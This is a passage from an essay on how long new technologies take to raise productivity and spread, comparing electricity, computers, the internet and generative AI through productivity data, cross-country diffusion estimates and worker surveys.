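The familiar lag of about 40 years runs from around 1880 to when gains appear in the national manufacturing data. Ending it when electricity reached half of factory capacity changes the lag by only a year, but ending it at the local gains cuts it in half. If the estimate for 1900 is right, the 40-year figure greatly overstates how long factories near waterfalls had to wait to benefit from electricity.

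The table also makes the date of the surge look more exact than it is. David and Wright put the trend in manufacturing output per hour at 1.5 percent a year from 1899 to 1914 and 5.1 percent from 1919 to 1929. Wartime disruptions make it hard to say when the trend changed in the five years between those periods. Ending the count in 1914 would shorten every lag in the last column by five years.

The lag is longer when measured across the whole private economy instead of manufacturing alone. Total factor productivity in the private economy rose by only about 22 percent in the 1920s, because farming and many services improved much more slowly than factories. In *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (2003), Alexander Field argued that it grew faster in the 1930s, despite the Depression. Growth had slowed in manufacturing by then, but it had sped up in transport, trade and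 other industries. If the lag runs from the first central stations to the economy's fastest productivity growth, it is at least 48 years, counting to 1929. But Field credits much of the later growth to other causes, including new roads and industrial research, so this may be the wrong end date for electricity.

Electricity also changed jobs over a longer period. Paul Gaggl and colleagues found that between 1910 and 1940 it moved workers out of farming and into jobs operating machines, mainly as power lines reached rural areas. Only about 10 percent of American farms had electricity in 1930, when factories had almost finished adopting it. The lag from the first central stations to the 10 percent threshold was about 22 years for factory power and 49 for farms.

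## Computing: investment data and the productivity revival of the 1990s

American labour productivity grew 1.5 percent a year from 1987 to 1994, 2.8 percent from 1995 to 2004 and 1.3 percent from 2005 to 2015, according to Brookings' *The Slowdown in Manufacturing Productivity Growth* (2017). Economists usually date the end of computing's lag to the acceleration around 1995, but they disagree much more about when the lag began.

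| Start event | What a business could buy | Years to 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| ENIAC, an early electronic computer, 1945 | Nothing yet | 50 |
| Transistor, 1947 | Nothing yet | 48 |
| First commercial computers, 1951 | A room-sized machine for very large organisations | 44 |
| Intel's microprocessor, 1971 | A chip for calculators and other equipment | 24 |
| Mass-market personal computers, 1977 | A desktop machine with little business software | 18 |
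| IBM PC, 1981 | A standard office machine | 14 |
| Commercial internet, 1995 | Access to a public network | 0 |

### One technology or several

The count has to start in the 1940s if all of these are one technology, but if they are several, it can start with whichever one the user needed. Edquist and Henrekson start with the transistor because they study information and communication technology as a whole, including satellites, fibre-optic cables and mobile phones. The transistor is an odd starting point for computers alone, since ENIAC and the first commercial machines ran on vacuum tubes. Some of the researchers they cite separate a fundamental breakthrough, such as the integrated circuit, from products that depend on it, such as the personal computer and the internet, just as they separate the steam engine from the railway.

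Prices help show when each use of computers became worthwhile. Triplett (1998), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, estimates that the price of computing power fell by a factor of more than 2,000 in the 45 years or so after commercial computers appeared, or about 15.5 percent a year. At that rate, a task worth a hundredth of what the first buyers would have paid for the computing power it required became worth computerising after about 27 years, around 1978.

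Industries also adopted computers at different times. Jovanovic and Rousseau start the computer era in 1971, when computers and software reached 1 percent of the capital stock in the median industry. The same rule gave them 1894 for electricity. By 1975 the share was above 5 percent in six of their 62 industries, while some others adopted little before 1985. The lag to 1995 was therefore more than 20 years for the early adopters and less than 10 for the late ones.

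1951 and 1971 are both defensible start dates for the national productivity acceleration, because mainframes, chips and software all contributed to it. The IBM PC is a reasonable start only for office work. The commercial internet doesn't work as a start because few firms were using it when the acceleration began, though it may have helped growth later.

### Solow's paradox

The economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* of July 12, 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." By Triplett's figures, American labour productivity grew 2.9 percent a year from 1948 to 1973 and 1.1 percent a year afterwards, while total factor productivity growth fell from 1.9 percent to 0.2 percent. People who quoted Solow often confused the question of why computers weren't raising growth with the question of why growth had fallen. Griliches thought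 the fall was "not a computer problem".

One answer to the first puzzle was that, in money terms, computers weren't everywhere. They made up only about 2 percent of the capital stock. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, reports a calculation by Daniel Sichel for 1987 to 1993, when the stock of hardware grew about 17 percent a year and earned 0.9 percent of national income, and software grew 15 percent and earned 0.7 percent:

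contribution to yearly growth = (17 × 0.009) + (15 × 0.007) = about 0.26 percentage points

Higher returns would not have changed this much. Sichel and Stephen Oliner had already tried assuming that computers earned far more than other equipment, which raised hardware's contribution only from about 0.2 points to 0.3 or 0.4.

Other economists thought the gains were real but that statisticians had missed them. More than 70 percent of private computer investment went to trade, finance, insurance, property and services, where output is hard to measure. In Triplett's example, a cash machine transaction costs a bank about half as much as one with a teller, but customers make about twice as many, so the bank saves nothing. Customers gain convenience, which the accounts leave out. He thought that such errors did understate productivity growth, but by too little to explain the slowdown after 1973.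 The slowdown was also abrupt, whereas mismeasurement would have grown gradually as services expanded.

David answered that firms needed time to reorganise. In the 1970s some offices bought computers built for a single job, such as word processing. In the 1980s general-purpose personal computers replaced them, and each office then had to adapt the machine and its software to its own work. Many firms kept their mainframes and used the new machines largely as terminals. David compared this to group drive, which kept shafts and belts in the factory.

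If computers were too small a share of capital to raise productivity much, their effect should grow as firms buy more of them. If the gains were mismeasured, they might never appear in the statistics. If firms had to reorganise before they could benefit, the gains should appear in the industries that use computers, some years after the purchase.

### Growth accounting after 1995

Bosworth and Triplett (2001) report in *What's New About the New Economy?* that information-processing equipment and software rose from 9 percent of American business investment in 1990 to 22 percent in 1999. These shares measure spending without adjusting for quality, so computing power grew far more than they indicate.

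Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, then repeated their growth accounting. Labour productivity growth rose from roughly 1.5 percent a year in the first half of the decade to 2.6 percent in the second. Greater use of computers, software and communications equipment accounted for about 0.45 percentage points of the rise. More efficient production of computers and the chips inside them accounted for another quarter of the rise. Together these explain about two-thirds of the acceleration, whereas Oliner and Sichel had found only a modest contribution through the early 1990s with the same method.

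This supports the view that computers had been too small a share of capital. It is weaker evidence about reorganisation, because growth accounting assumes that a computer earns the same return as any other equipment, however people use it. Better evidence comes from the industries where growth picked up. Edquist and Henrekson cite a McKinsey Global Institute study that found most of the acceleration in retail trade, wholesale trade, finance, and the computer and chip industries. The first three use computers heavily and are among the industries whose gains were supposedly too hard to measure.

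Economists at the time had trouble seeing the acceleration. Triplett was still reviewing explanations for the paradox in May 1998, about three years after the acceleration began. In January 2000 David wrote that labour productivity had grown only 0.83 percent a year from 1988 to 1996, and that most academic economists thought it too early to call the recent improvement lasting. So a careful economist in 1998 could have recorded computing's lag as censored at 47 years from the first commercial machines, although we now say it ended at 44.

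### Returns inside firms

In *Paradox Lost?* (1996), Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found returns to computers in company data from before national productivity growth accelerated. They studied 367 large American firms from 1987 to 1991 and estimated how output varied with each firm's computers, other capital and labour. An extra dollar of computer capital was associated with about 81 cents of extra output a year. Computers lose value quickly, but even if they lost a third of it each year, the return after depreciation would be 48 cents, far more than most equipment earns.

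If this result marks the end of computing's lag, the lag was 36 to 40 years from the first commercial machines, or 6 to 10 years from the IBM PC. Using the national figures, it was 44 or 14 years. Both sets of estimates can be right, because computers were still too small a share of capital to noticeably affect the national total. Electricity similarly brought gains near hydroelectric plants before the national surge.

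The 81-cent figure may still be too high. Well-run firms may buy more computers, and they would have produced more even without them. Some of the gain may also have come at the expense of competitors. Triplett mentions stock market research that concluded that better information mostly changed who made the money and added nothing to the total.

Brynjolfsson and Hitt later compared changes in computer use with changes in productivity at 527 large firms from 1987 to 1994, a method that removes any permanent advantage of good management. The productivity gains roughly matched the cost of the computers over one year, but were up to five times as large over five to seven years. They attributed the difference to new ways of working that firms introduced alongside the computers. This supports the reorganisation explanation, but suggests a delay of several years inside each firm rather than several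 decades.

### Quality-adjusted prices

Much of the measured gain depends on how statisticians account for improvements in computers. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 computers a year and sells them for $2,000 each. The next year, the same staff makes 1,000 computers that are twice as powerful and sell for the same price. If statisticians count machines, productivity hasn't changed. A hedonic price index instead estimates what buyers pay for features such as speed and memory. If buyers pay twice as much for twice the power, the price of a given amount of computing power has halved and the factory's productivity has doubled.

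With such adjustments, labour productivity in the American industry that makes computers and electronics grew 26.6 percent a year from 1996 to 2003, according to Edquist and Henrekson. Manufacturers of information and communication technology produced about 2.6 percent of national output. Productivity growth of 25 percent a year in an industry of that size adds about 0.65 percentage points to national growth. If statisticians measured only 5 percent, it would add 0.13 points. The effect on the acceleration is smaller than this gap suggests, because statisticians were already adjusting computer prices before 1995. The method also doesn't explain all of the growth, since these industries grew fast in Finland, Germany and Britain, which didn't use hedonic indexes.

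Nobody has a consistent index of this kind for steam engines or electricity, but Edquist built one for Swedish electric motors. Based on his index, labour productivity in Sweden's electrical machinery industry grew 12.1 percent a year in the 1920s, compared with 3.9 percent in conventional figures for the American industry. Sweden may in fact have done better, but similar adjustments would probably raise the American figure too. The lack of such adjustments may partly explain why motor makers seem to have gained less than computer makers.

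The end date of the productivity revival has the same problem. *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) found that information technology raised productivity less after 2004, but also that the official price index for microprocessors may have badly understated their improvement. In a presentation on this work, Sichel estimated that quality-adjusted chip prices fell about 30 percent a year, while the official index showed almost no decline.

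### David's comparison as a forecast

When David compared the computer with the dynamo in 1990, he chose a start date for each. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* reprints a passage in which he noted that an observer in 1900 was as many years from Edison's lamp and first power stations as his own readers were from Intel's memory chip and microprocessor, which he dated to 1969 and 1970. Manufacturing productivity surged from 1919, 38 years after the first central stations. The same lag, counted from the microprocessor's usual date of 1971, would put the computer's productivity surge in 2009. The American acceleration came 14 years earlier, in 1995, and had ended by 2009.

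Starting from the first commercial computers, in 1951, would have worked better. They are the closer match for commercial power stations, and adding 38 years gives 1989, which is six years too early. A forecaster using the 1951 start date in 1990 would have said the surge was already due.

David denied that he was predicting anything. In his 2000 paper he wrote that the history of electricity was a reason not to be disappointed yet, but that it couldn't show when a surge would come or whether one would come at all. His advice to be patient turned out well, since growth picked up within about five years. But the advice could hardly have been proved wrong by then, because the electrical timetable would still have been a reason for patience if productivity had stayed flat until 2005.

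His account also links the largest gains to a technology passing the halfway mark. By his measure, computers provided 18 percent of the services of business equipment in 1992, and he extrapolated a share of just under 38 percent for 1997. Productivity growth therefore began to accelerate when the computer share was still well below half. This is an imperfect test of his account, because his computer figures adjust for quality and his motor figures count only horsepower.

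Triplett had objected to comparing computers with electricity in 1998, mainly because of prices. Computing power had become more than two thousand times cheaper in roughly its first four decades, while electricity prices, by David's own account, only began to fall in their fourth decade. David replied that firms pay for a computing service, including software, and that by Sichel's estimates the price of this service fell 7.9 percent a year from 1987 to 1993. The price of electricity fell 1.3 percent a year from 1892 to 1902, which David considered the equivalent stage, but 6.8 percent a year over the next decade and 10 percent a year from 1912 to 1920. The price of computing services therefore fell either about six times as fast as that of electricity or more slowly, depending on which years of electricity prices are used. Jovanovic and Rousseau, who compare the prices of the technologies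 themselves, say the price of information technology fell at least 100 times faster.

David's measure is better for an office deciding whether to computerise, because the office has to pay for software as well as the machine. Triplett's is closer to the true cost for a laboratory that mostly needs calculations.

Triplett also argued that electricity and computers spread in a different order. Electricity at first mainly allowed people to do new things, while water and steam power survived alongside it for decades. Computers quickly replaced mechanical calculators and punched-card machines. Firms then computerised their most valuable tasks first, so each later use was worth less than the one before. On that reasoning, large gains were more likely to be in the past than in the future. The 1990s revival is only partial evidence against this, because some of it came from cheaper chip production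 rather than new uses.

### Sliding one era along the other

In *Will History Repeat Itself?*, Chad Syverson (2013) overlaid productivity series from the electrical and computing eras and found similar patterns, including a slowdown in the electrical era at about the same stage as the one of 2004–12. Productivity growth accelerated after the electrical slowdown, so it might do so again after the recent one. Sichel built an optimistic "second-wave" growth scenario on this idea.

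The match depends on how many years separate the two series. Syverson's (2018) slides, *Why Is Productivity Growth Slow?*, compare 1890–1940 with 1970–2020, a shift of 80 years. With that shift, the 2004–12 slowdown lines up with 1924–32, and the next acceleration would begin around 2012. The table shows the results of other shifts.

| Events matched | Shift in years | Manufacturing surge of 1919 lines up with | Acceleration after 1932 lines up with |
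|---|---|---|---|
| First power stations, 1881, and first commercial computers, 1951 | 70 | 1989 | 2002 |
| 1 percent of the median industry, 1894 and 1971 | 77 | 1996 | 2009 |
| Syverson's axes, 1890 and 1970 | 80 | 1999 | 2012 |
| First power stations, 1881, and microprocessor, 1971 | 90 | 2009 | 2022 |

The 77-year shift comes from Jovanovic and Rousseau's adoption rule, which uses no productivity data. It dates the first acceleration almost exactly but puts the second in 2009, in the middle of a decade when productivity grew only 1.3 percent a year. Syverson's own shift dates the second little better, since in June 2018 he was still giving talks about why growth was slow. The 90-year shift puts the second acceleration later but misses the first by 14 years.

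Both series go from slow growth to fast and back to slow, so shifting one of them by some number of years will always make them look alike. If the expected acceleration doesn't come, a forecaster can shift the series a few more years and predict a later one. The electrical series is also a doubtful guide to a second wave, because Field attributes much of the growth of the 1930s to roads and industrial research.

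### Europe's unfinished lag

In the European Union, labour productivity growth fell in the second half of the 1990s. But Europe had successful computer and electronics makers. In all five European countries that Edquist and Henrekson studied, the industry with the fastest productivity growth made computers or electronics. Finland and Sweden did especially well in communications equipment. If the lag ends when productivity rises among the makers, it ended in Europe at about the same time as in the United States.

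Most of the gap in productivity growth between the United States and Europe came from industries that used computers. Edquist and Henrekson cite estimates by Bart van Ark and colleagues that retail trade, wholesale trade and finance accounted for 0.9 percentage points of a 1.1-point gap. This may be because American institutions and policies adapted faster to the new technology. European shops and banks could buy the same computers, so the date the technology became available can't explain the gap.

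If the lag ends only when national productivity growth accelerates, Europe's had not ended by 2001. It was already more than 50 years counted from the first commercial computers, or more than 20 counted from the IBM PC. It may never have a clear end, because if European growth picked up decades after the American revival, which was over by 2005, economists would have many other technologies to credit. Leaving Europe out would make the American lag of 44 years look typical.

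## Adoption curves fitted across countries and technologies

Most of the lags discussed so far come from Britain and the United States, which were usually among the first countries to use a new technology. To estimate how long other countries took, economists have fitted curves to national records of usage. The best-known estimate comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which covers 15 technologies in 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

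### How a curve gives an adoption date

Few countries recorded what share of their firms or households used a technology, but many recorded totals, such as the tonnage of their steamships. Totals depend on both how many users a technology has and how much each one uses it, and the logistic curve often fits them badly. Comin and Mestieri's survey *Technology Diffusion* describes a test on 3,921 technology-country pairs, in which the logistic curve fit poorly in 53 percent of cases. The most common reason was that usage had no fixed ceiling. For example, people keep using more electricity after every home has a connection.

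Comin and Hobijn therefore used a different curve. Leaving out its adjustments for national income, it is:

log of usage = a + b × year + c × ln(year − T)

T is the year in which the country adopted the technology. The last term grows quickly at first and then more and more slowly. If c is 1, it adds about 10 percent to usage in the tenth year after T but only 2 percent in the fiftieth. The more sharply a country's growth is still slowing, the more recently it must have adopted the technology. The bend in the curve therefore gives the adoption date, but the level of usage doesn't, because heavier usage only means a higher a.

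Comin and Hobijn estimated b and c from American records, assumed that they were the same everywhere, and then found a and T for each country. Finally, they subtracted an invention date taken from the history of the technology:

adoption lag = T − invention date

An earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008), gives a mean lag of 47 years and a median of 35, along with results for each technology. T is the starting date that best fits the whole later path of usage, so it can fall years after first use. For electricity, the invention date is 1882, when Edison's Pearl Street station opened in New York, and the estimated American lag is 20 years. That puts T at 1902, but Americans were buying electricity before then. At T, a country may still be decades away from half its people using the technology.

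The date also depends on what the records count. Nigeria's estimated adoption date for steam and motor ships is 1959, although British steamships had served its ports since the 1850s. Nigeria founded a national shipping line in 1959, so the estimate probably reflects when the country acquired its own fleet.

Comin and Hobijn discarded any estimate that put adoption more than ten years before invention, which removed almost a third of their 1,278 cases. This rule removes some estimates that are much too early but none that are much too late, so noisy data probably make the average lag too long. Missing data may make it too short, because poor countries tended to adopt late and often have no usable records for the older technologies.

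### Moving the invention date

The invention date used for ships is 1788, the year of the first American patent on a steamboat design. The year of Robert Fulton's commercial steamboat, 1807, is at least as good a choice. The table shows the lags measured from both dates.

| Country | Estimated adoption date | Lag from the 1788 patent | Lag from Fulton's boat, 1807 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1813 | 25 | 6 |
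| Argentina | 1868 | 80 | 61 |
| Japan | 1901 | 113 | 94 |
| Nigeria | 1959 | 171 | 152 |

Every lag falls by 19 years, and Japan remains 88 years behind the United States. The method is therefore much better at comparing countries than at saying how long a technology took to spread. (Japan's date is weak for another reason: the curve fits its records badly because the country lost most of its merchant fleet in the Second World War.)

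The choice of start date does change the ratios between countries' lags. Japan's lag is 4.5 times the American lag when counted from 1788 and almost 16 times when counted from 1807. A very late invention date can also remove countries from the sample. Starting from the Atlantic crossings of 1838 would put American adoption 25 years before the invention, so the rule for implausible estimates would discard the American estimate.

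Comin and Hobijn's 15 invention dates mark different kinds of event. Ships start from a patent, cars from Gottlieb Daimler's first vehicle, aircraft from the Wright brothers' flight, cellphones from the first call on a portable one, and railways and electricity from commercial service. Electricity's mean lag is 57 years counted from the start of service at Pearl Street, but it would be 108 years counted from Faraday's discovery of 1831, which is closer to the kind of event they chose for aircraft. That change would raise the average for all 15 technologies from 47 years to about 53. Personal computers have a mean lag of 14 years counted from 1973, when the first computer based on a microprocessor appeared, but it would be 10 years counted from the mass-market machines of 1977.

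Two versions of a later paper in the same line of work happen to show how the choice of invention date changes the estimated lag. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri Ferrer, 2013) dated synthetic fibre to 1924 and found a mean lag of 38 years. The 2017 version used 1931 and found a mean lag of 29 years. The average adoption date moved only from 1962 to 1960, so the later invention date accounts for seven of the nine years' difference.

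Invention dates also affect the finding that has attracted the most interest, which is that newer technologies arrive sooner after their invention. In the 2008 draft, Comin and Hobijn found that the average lag shrinks by 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented. But an invention dated 20 years too early looks 20 years older and 20 years slower to spread, while one dated too late looks newer and faster. Random errors in the dates therefore create an apparent acceleration even if the true lags never changed. If the 15 dates are typically off by 20 years, this effect alone would shorten the lag by about one year per decade, a quarter of the decline they found, so most of the trend would remain.

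### Arrival and intensity

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries. The mean lag they estimated is 42 years, ranging from 6 for the internet to 130 for mechanised spinning spindles. They also used the height of each country's curve to measure how intensively people use a technology once it has arrived.

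Adoption lags shrank everywhere, but faster outside the West, so poor countries now get new technologies almost as soon as rich ones. The gap in intensity of use widened, however. On average, countries outside the West use a technology about half as intensively as Western ones, and the gap is larger for recent inventions. The 2013 version illustrates this with two pairs of countries. Indonesia was 131 years behind Britain in adopting steam and motor ships, while Vietnam was only 11 years behind the United States in adopting personal computers. After allowing for these delays and for the size of each economy, Britain still had about two and a half times as much shipping as Indonesia, and the United States had about five times as many computers as Vietnam.

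Comin and Mestieri assumed that the bend in the curve is the same in every country. When they let it vary, they could not reject a common bend in 94 percent of cases. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because noisy data make any hypothesis hard to reject. They also measured convergence by comparing percentage changes in lags, which fell by 0.76 percent for each later year of invention in the West and 1.06 percent elsewhere. These percentages depend on the invention date, as does the ratio between Japan and the United States. Gaps measured in years don't have this problem, and they narrowed too. In the 2008 draft, sub-Saharan Africa adopted ships 24 years later than the average country, but cellphones and the internet only one or two years later.

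An early arrival date is therefore a poor predictor of economic effect. Comin and Mestieri estimate that differences in technology diffusion explain three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries since 1820. In the twentieth century, most of this effect came from differences in how intensively countries used technologies.

### How much of the recent acceleration is real?

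Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) published the most recent estimates in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) working paper. They added renewable energy, electric cars and three generations of mobile networks, for a total of 31 technologies, and found a mean lag of 41 years. According to the abstract, lags fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000.

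The second figure, 15 years, doesn't match the study's results. The only technologies in the study invented after 2000 are 3G and 4G, with mean lags of 7 and 2 years. Fifteen is closer to the average for all the technologies invented since 1950, which works out to about 17 years. The average for earlier technologies is about 55 years.

Some of the difference between recent technologies comes from the choice of start event. In the next table, the arrival date is the invention date plus the mean lag.

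| Technology | Start event | Average arrival | Mean lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | Silicon cell at Bell Labs, 1954 | 2010 | 56 |
| Electric cars | General Motors prototype, 1973 | 2010 | 37 |
| Cellphones | First call on a portable phone, 1973 | 1987 | 14 |
| 2G networks | Commercial launch in Finland, 1991 | 1999 | 8 |
| 3G networks | Commercial launch in Japan, 2001 | 2008 | 7 |
| 4G networks | Commercial launch in Norway, 2009 | 2011 | 2 |

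Solar power, electric cars and 4G arrived within about a year of each other, but their lags are 56, 37 and 2 years. Fink and colleagues conclude that digital technologies spread faster than green ones. That may be true, but they dated solar power from a laboratory and 4G from a product that customers could buy. Inconsistent start dates also affect comparisons between mobile networks. Dating cellphones from the first commercial cellular service, which opened in Tokyo in 1979, gives them a lag of 8 years, the same as 2G.

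The three mobile generations don't explain the whole fall in lags since the nineteenth century. Without them, the average lag for technologies invented since 1950 rises only from 17 years to about 20. The fall also remains when lags are measured from the same stage of each technology. Counted from the first commercial service, rail freight took 75 years, electricity 49 and 2G 8.

2G mobile networks were easier to roll out than electricity because mobile companies could put the equipment on masts they already owned and sell the service to customers they already had, while electricity companies had to build everything. Fink and colleagues also measured mobile networks by how many people lived within range of a signal, whether or not they used it, but measured electricity by how much power was generated.

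Censoring is the other possible cause. The data for 4G end in 2023, 14 years after its launch, so nobody could have observed a lag of 20 years. Fink and colleagues estimate that a tenth of countries adopted the telephone within about a year of its invention in 1876, but half took 54 years or more. A researcher in 1890 would therefore have seen only the fast adopters and reported a mean lag well under 14 years, instead of 51.

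Fink and colleagues kept estimates for 4G from only 32 of their 139 countries, and nearly all of these have lags of four years or less. Other countries were slower. Egypt got 4G in 2017 and Ukraine in 2018, eight and nine years after the launch in Norway. If the other 107 countries had all waited until 2023, the mean lag would be about 11 years instead of 2. Censoring could therefore account for the entire drop in the mean lag from 2G to 4G, but even 11 years is much less than the 49 years for electricity.

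This undermines one of their more striking results. They find that lags fell by 0.9 percent for each later year of invention before 1990, but by 5.7 percent per year after 1990. The second figure rests entirely on 2G, 3G and 4G, for which a slow country's adoption could be recorded over 32, 22 and 14 years respectively. Lags would have seemed to fall across these three technologies even if the actual lags had not changed.

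The evidence that adoption lags shortened over a longer period is stronger. Countries had a century to adopt the aeroplane before Comin and Hobijn's data end in 2003, so censoring should have little effect on its estimated lag. The mean lag was 34 years for passenger aviation and 44 for air freight, compared with 118 for ships. Comin and Hobijn also found almost the same trend in lags before and after 1950.

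### Usage lags

*World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) mostly avoids the problem of choosing an invention date. It measures a country's usage lag as the number of years since the United States last had the level of usage that the country has now. In 1990, for example, Uruguay produced as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949, so its usage lag was 41 years. Spain had as many personal computers per person in 2002 as the United States had in 1989, a lag of 13 years.

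The calculation needs a long series of American data but only one observation from the other country. Comin and colleagues use an invention date only when American records don't go back far enough, and they then set American usage to zero in that year. Because they measure usage per person, the lag reflects how heavily a technology is used as well as how widely. The lag can be very long even for a familiar product. In 1990, 70 of 112 countries had no more cars per person than the United States had in 1908, the year of the first Model T.

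A usage lag doesn't measure how long the leading country took to adopt a technology, so it can't help forecast when a new technology will affect the American economy. It also doesn't work for countries ahead of the United States, whose lags count as zero. In 2002, 32 of 145 countries had more cellphones per person than the United States.

Average usage lags are much shorter for recent technologies, but Comin and colleagues warned that this might be because the technologies were young. A country can't be 40 years behind in using something invented 29 years ago. One way to check is to divide the average lag by the technology's age, as in this table based on their figures.

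| Technology | Year measured | Age in years | Average usage lag | Lag as a share of age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1950 | 68 | 46 | 68 percent |
| Telephones | 1970 | 94 | 63 | 67 percent |
| Cars | 1990 | 105 | 66 | 63 percent |
| Passenger aviation | 1990 | 87 | 34 | 39 percent |
| Personal computers | 2002 | 29 | 18 | 62 percent |
| Internet | 2002 | 19 | 9 | 47 percent |
| Cellphones | 2002 | 29 | 8 | 28 percent |

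Measured this way, personal computers spread no faster than cars. The internet and cellphones appear to have spread faster, although slow early adoption of cellphones in the United States shortens other countries' measured lags. This check uses invention dates again, and the countries in the sample differ between technologies, so small differences mean little. But the drop in the estimated lag from 66 years for cars to 18 for computers is about what the difference in their ages alone would produce.

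### The chart of American households

People who argue that technologies spread ever faster often point to a chart by Nicholas Felton and Karl Hartig that shows the share of American households with various products. Electricity took about four decades to go from nothing to 70 percent of households, and telephones took about six. In 1996, Cox and Alm studied mostly household goods and also found that the time to reach a quarter of potential users had fallen over the twentieth century.

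Epoch AI fitted trend lines to the chart's data in 2025. In its fit, the time to reach 70 percent of households fell from around 40 years for a technology introduced in 1900 to around 17 for one introduced in 2000. Extending the lines to 2022, the year of ChatGPT's release, gives about 8 years to reach 10 percent, 10.5 to reach 30 percent, 12 to reach 50 percent and 13 to reach 70 percent.

Epoch AI used only technologies that had reached all four levels. Its data end in 2005, when the internet, for example, had not reached 70 percent. A product introduced in 1900 therefore had 105 years to qualify, while one introduced in 1980 had only 25. If a third of products in every period took 20 years to reach 70 percent, a third took 40 and a third took 60, all of the products from 1900 would qualify, with an average of 40 years. Those from 1950 would average 30, because the slowest would drop out,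 and from 1980 only the 20-year products would remain. The average would halve although adoption had not sped up, rather like Epoch AI's line.

The rule can also have the opposite effect at lower adoption levels. The internet reached 10 and 30 percent of households quickly, so leaving it out makes recent technologies look slower there. Epoch AI acknowledges the selection bias and writes that it doesn't substantially change its conclusions. That is reasonable for its main claim, that ChatGPT gained users unusually fast, because a trend that is too steep makes ChatGPT's growth look less unusual. The bias matters more for anyone using the 13 years as a forecast, because some products never reach 70 percent of households and the estimate applies only to those that do.

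Epoch AI estimates that 10 percent of Americans used ChatGPT weekly a little under two years after its release, and 30 percent did about six months after that. These figures count people rather than households, and the users needed no new device or wiring. Epoch AI also considers whether ChatGPT's release is the right start date. For each earlier event, the table takes ChatGPT's times and adds the years between that event and 2022.

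| Start event | Years to 10 percent | Years to 30 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Household trend, extended to 2022 | 8 | 10.5 |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 2 | 2.5 |
| GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, 2020 | 4 | 4.5 |
| The transformer, the design behind both, 2017 | 7 | 7.5 |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 12 | 12.5 |

Epoch AI points out that starting from GPT-3 makes little difference. Starting from the transformer puts AI only slightly ahead of the trend at 10 percent, and starting from AlexNet puts it behind at both levels. Epoch AI rejects any start before about 2020 because earlier language models were much less useful. This argument from viability suits a chart of products that households could buy. The transformer is a research design, so using it as the start date for AI would require dating electricity from Faraday's research to keep the comparison consistent.

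Epoch AI raises another problem with measuring the lag from the transformer's invention. Google reportedly used transformers in its search engine, which had billions of users, before the current chatbots appeared. If those searches count as use, more than 30 percent of Americans were using transformers, most of them unknowingly, before ChatGPT existed.

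## Surveys of AI use compared with computers and the internet

Surveys miss people who use AI without knowing it, but unlike the household chart, they let economists compare new and old technologies using nearly the same question. In October 1984, the US Census Bureau asked workers whether they directly used a computer for their job. Forty years later, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, asked, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?"

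Bick and colleagues surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 online about their use of AI. About 5,000 people responded in August 2024 and another 5,300 in November. The respondents came from a commercial panel of about 15 million people who have signed up to take surveys. Bick and colleagues weighted the answers so that the sample matched the government's labour survey in age, education, occupation and other characteristics.

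People who sign up for online surveys may be keener on technology than others of the same age and job. To check for this, Bick and colleagues compared their results with a Pew Research Center survey that sampled postal addresses and included people without internet access. Pew found that 27 percent of adults under 65 had ever used ChatGPT in February 2024, and the figure in the online panel was 29 percent later that year. The similar results are reassuring, although ChatGPT was gaining users between the two surveys.

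The two questions differ more in what they count than in how they are worded. The 1984 question covered any computer, so a bank clerk at a mainframe terminal would have answered yes, even though her machine did not derive from the personal computer. The AI survey began with a definition and three examples (ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney), and the quarter of respondents who had never heard of generative AI skipped the remaining questions. They count as non-users even if their office software had AI built in.

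Bick and colleagues counted from the first mass-market product of each technology: the IBM PC of August 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in April 1995 and ChatGPT in November 2022. They chose these dates partly by asking ChatGPT. They acknowledge in a footnote that three popular computers went on sale in 1977 and that counting from then would make computer adoption look slower. They preferred the IBM PC because it was the first computer to sell more than a million units.

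On these dates, 26.5 percent of workers used generative AI after two years, and 25 percent used a computer after three. The difference was much larger outside work, where 34 percent of adults used AI and only 5 percent had used a computer at home. A home computer was expensive in 1984, while anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free.

### How the result for workplaces changed

Bick and colleagues have published several versions of this study, and their conclusion about work has changed. The table shows their figures for late 2024, with the first row covering only August.

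| Version | Adults who use generative AI | Workers who used it in the past week | Adoption at work compared with PCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 39 percent | 24 percent | Similar |
| February and June 2025 | 40 percent | 23 percent | As fast |
| October 2025 | 45 percent | 27 percent | As fast |
| *Management Science*, 2026 | 45 percent | 27 percent | Faster |

The abstract of the first version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* described adoption as faster than that of the PC and the internet, without separating work from home. NBER's summary of that version, *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), separated the two and reported that 28 percent of workers used AI after two years, similar to the 25 percent who used computers after three. The 2025 revisions added this distinction to the abstract, which described AI as having spread "as fast as" the PC at work, and faster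 only when home use was also counted.

Bick, Blandin and Deming later revised their estimates for late 2024 upward. Their June 2025 draft still had the old figures, while the October 2025 revision of *Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* had the new ones. In their quarterly series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, the share for the third quarter of 2024 is now 33.3 percent, five points above the 28 percent they first published. This increase is larger than the growth over the following year, when the share rose to 37.4 percent. New weights or a different rule for excluding respondents could explain the change, but the abstracts give no reason.

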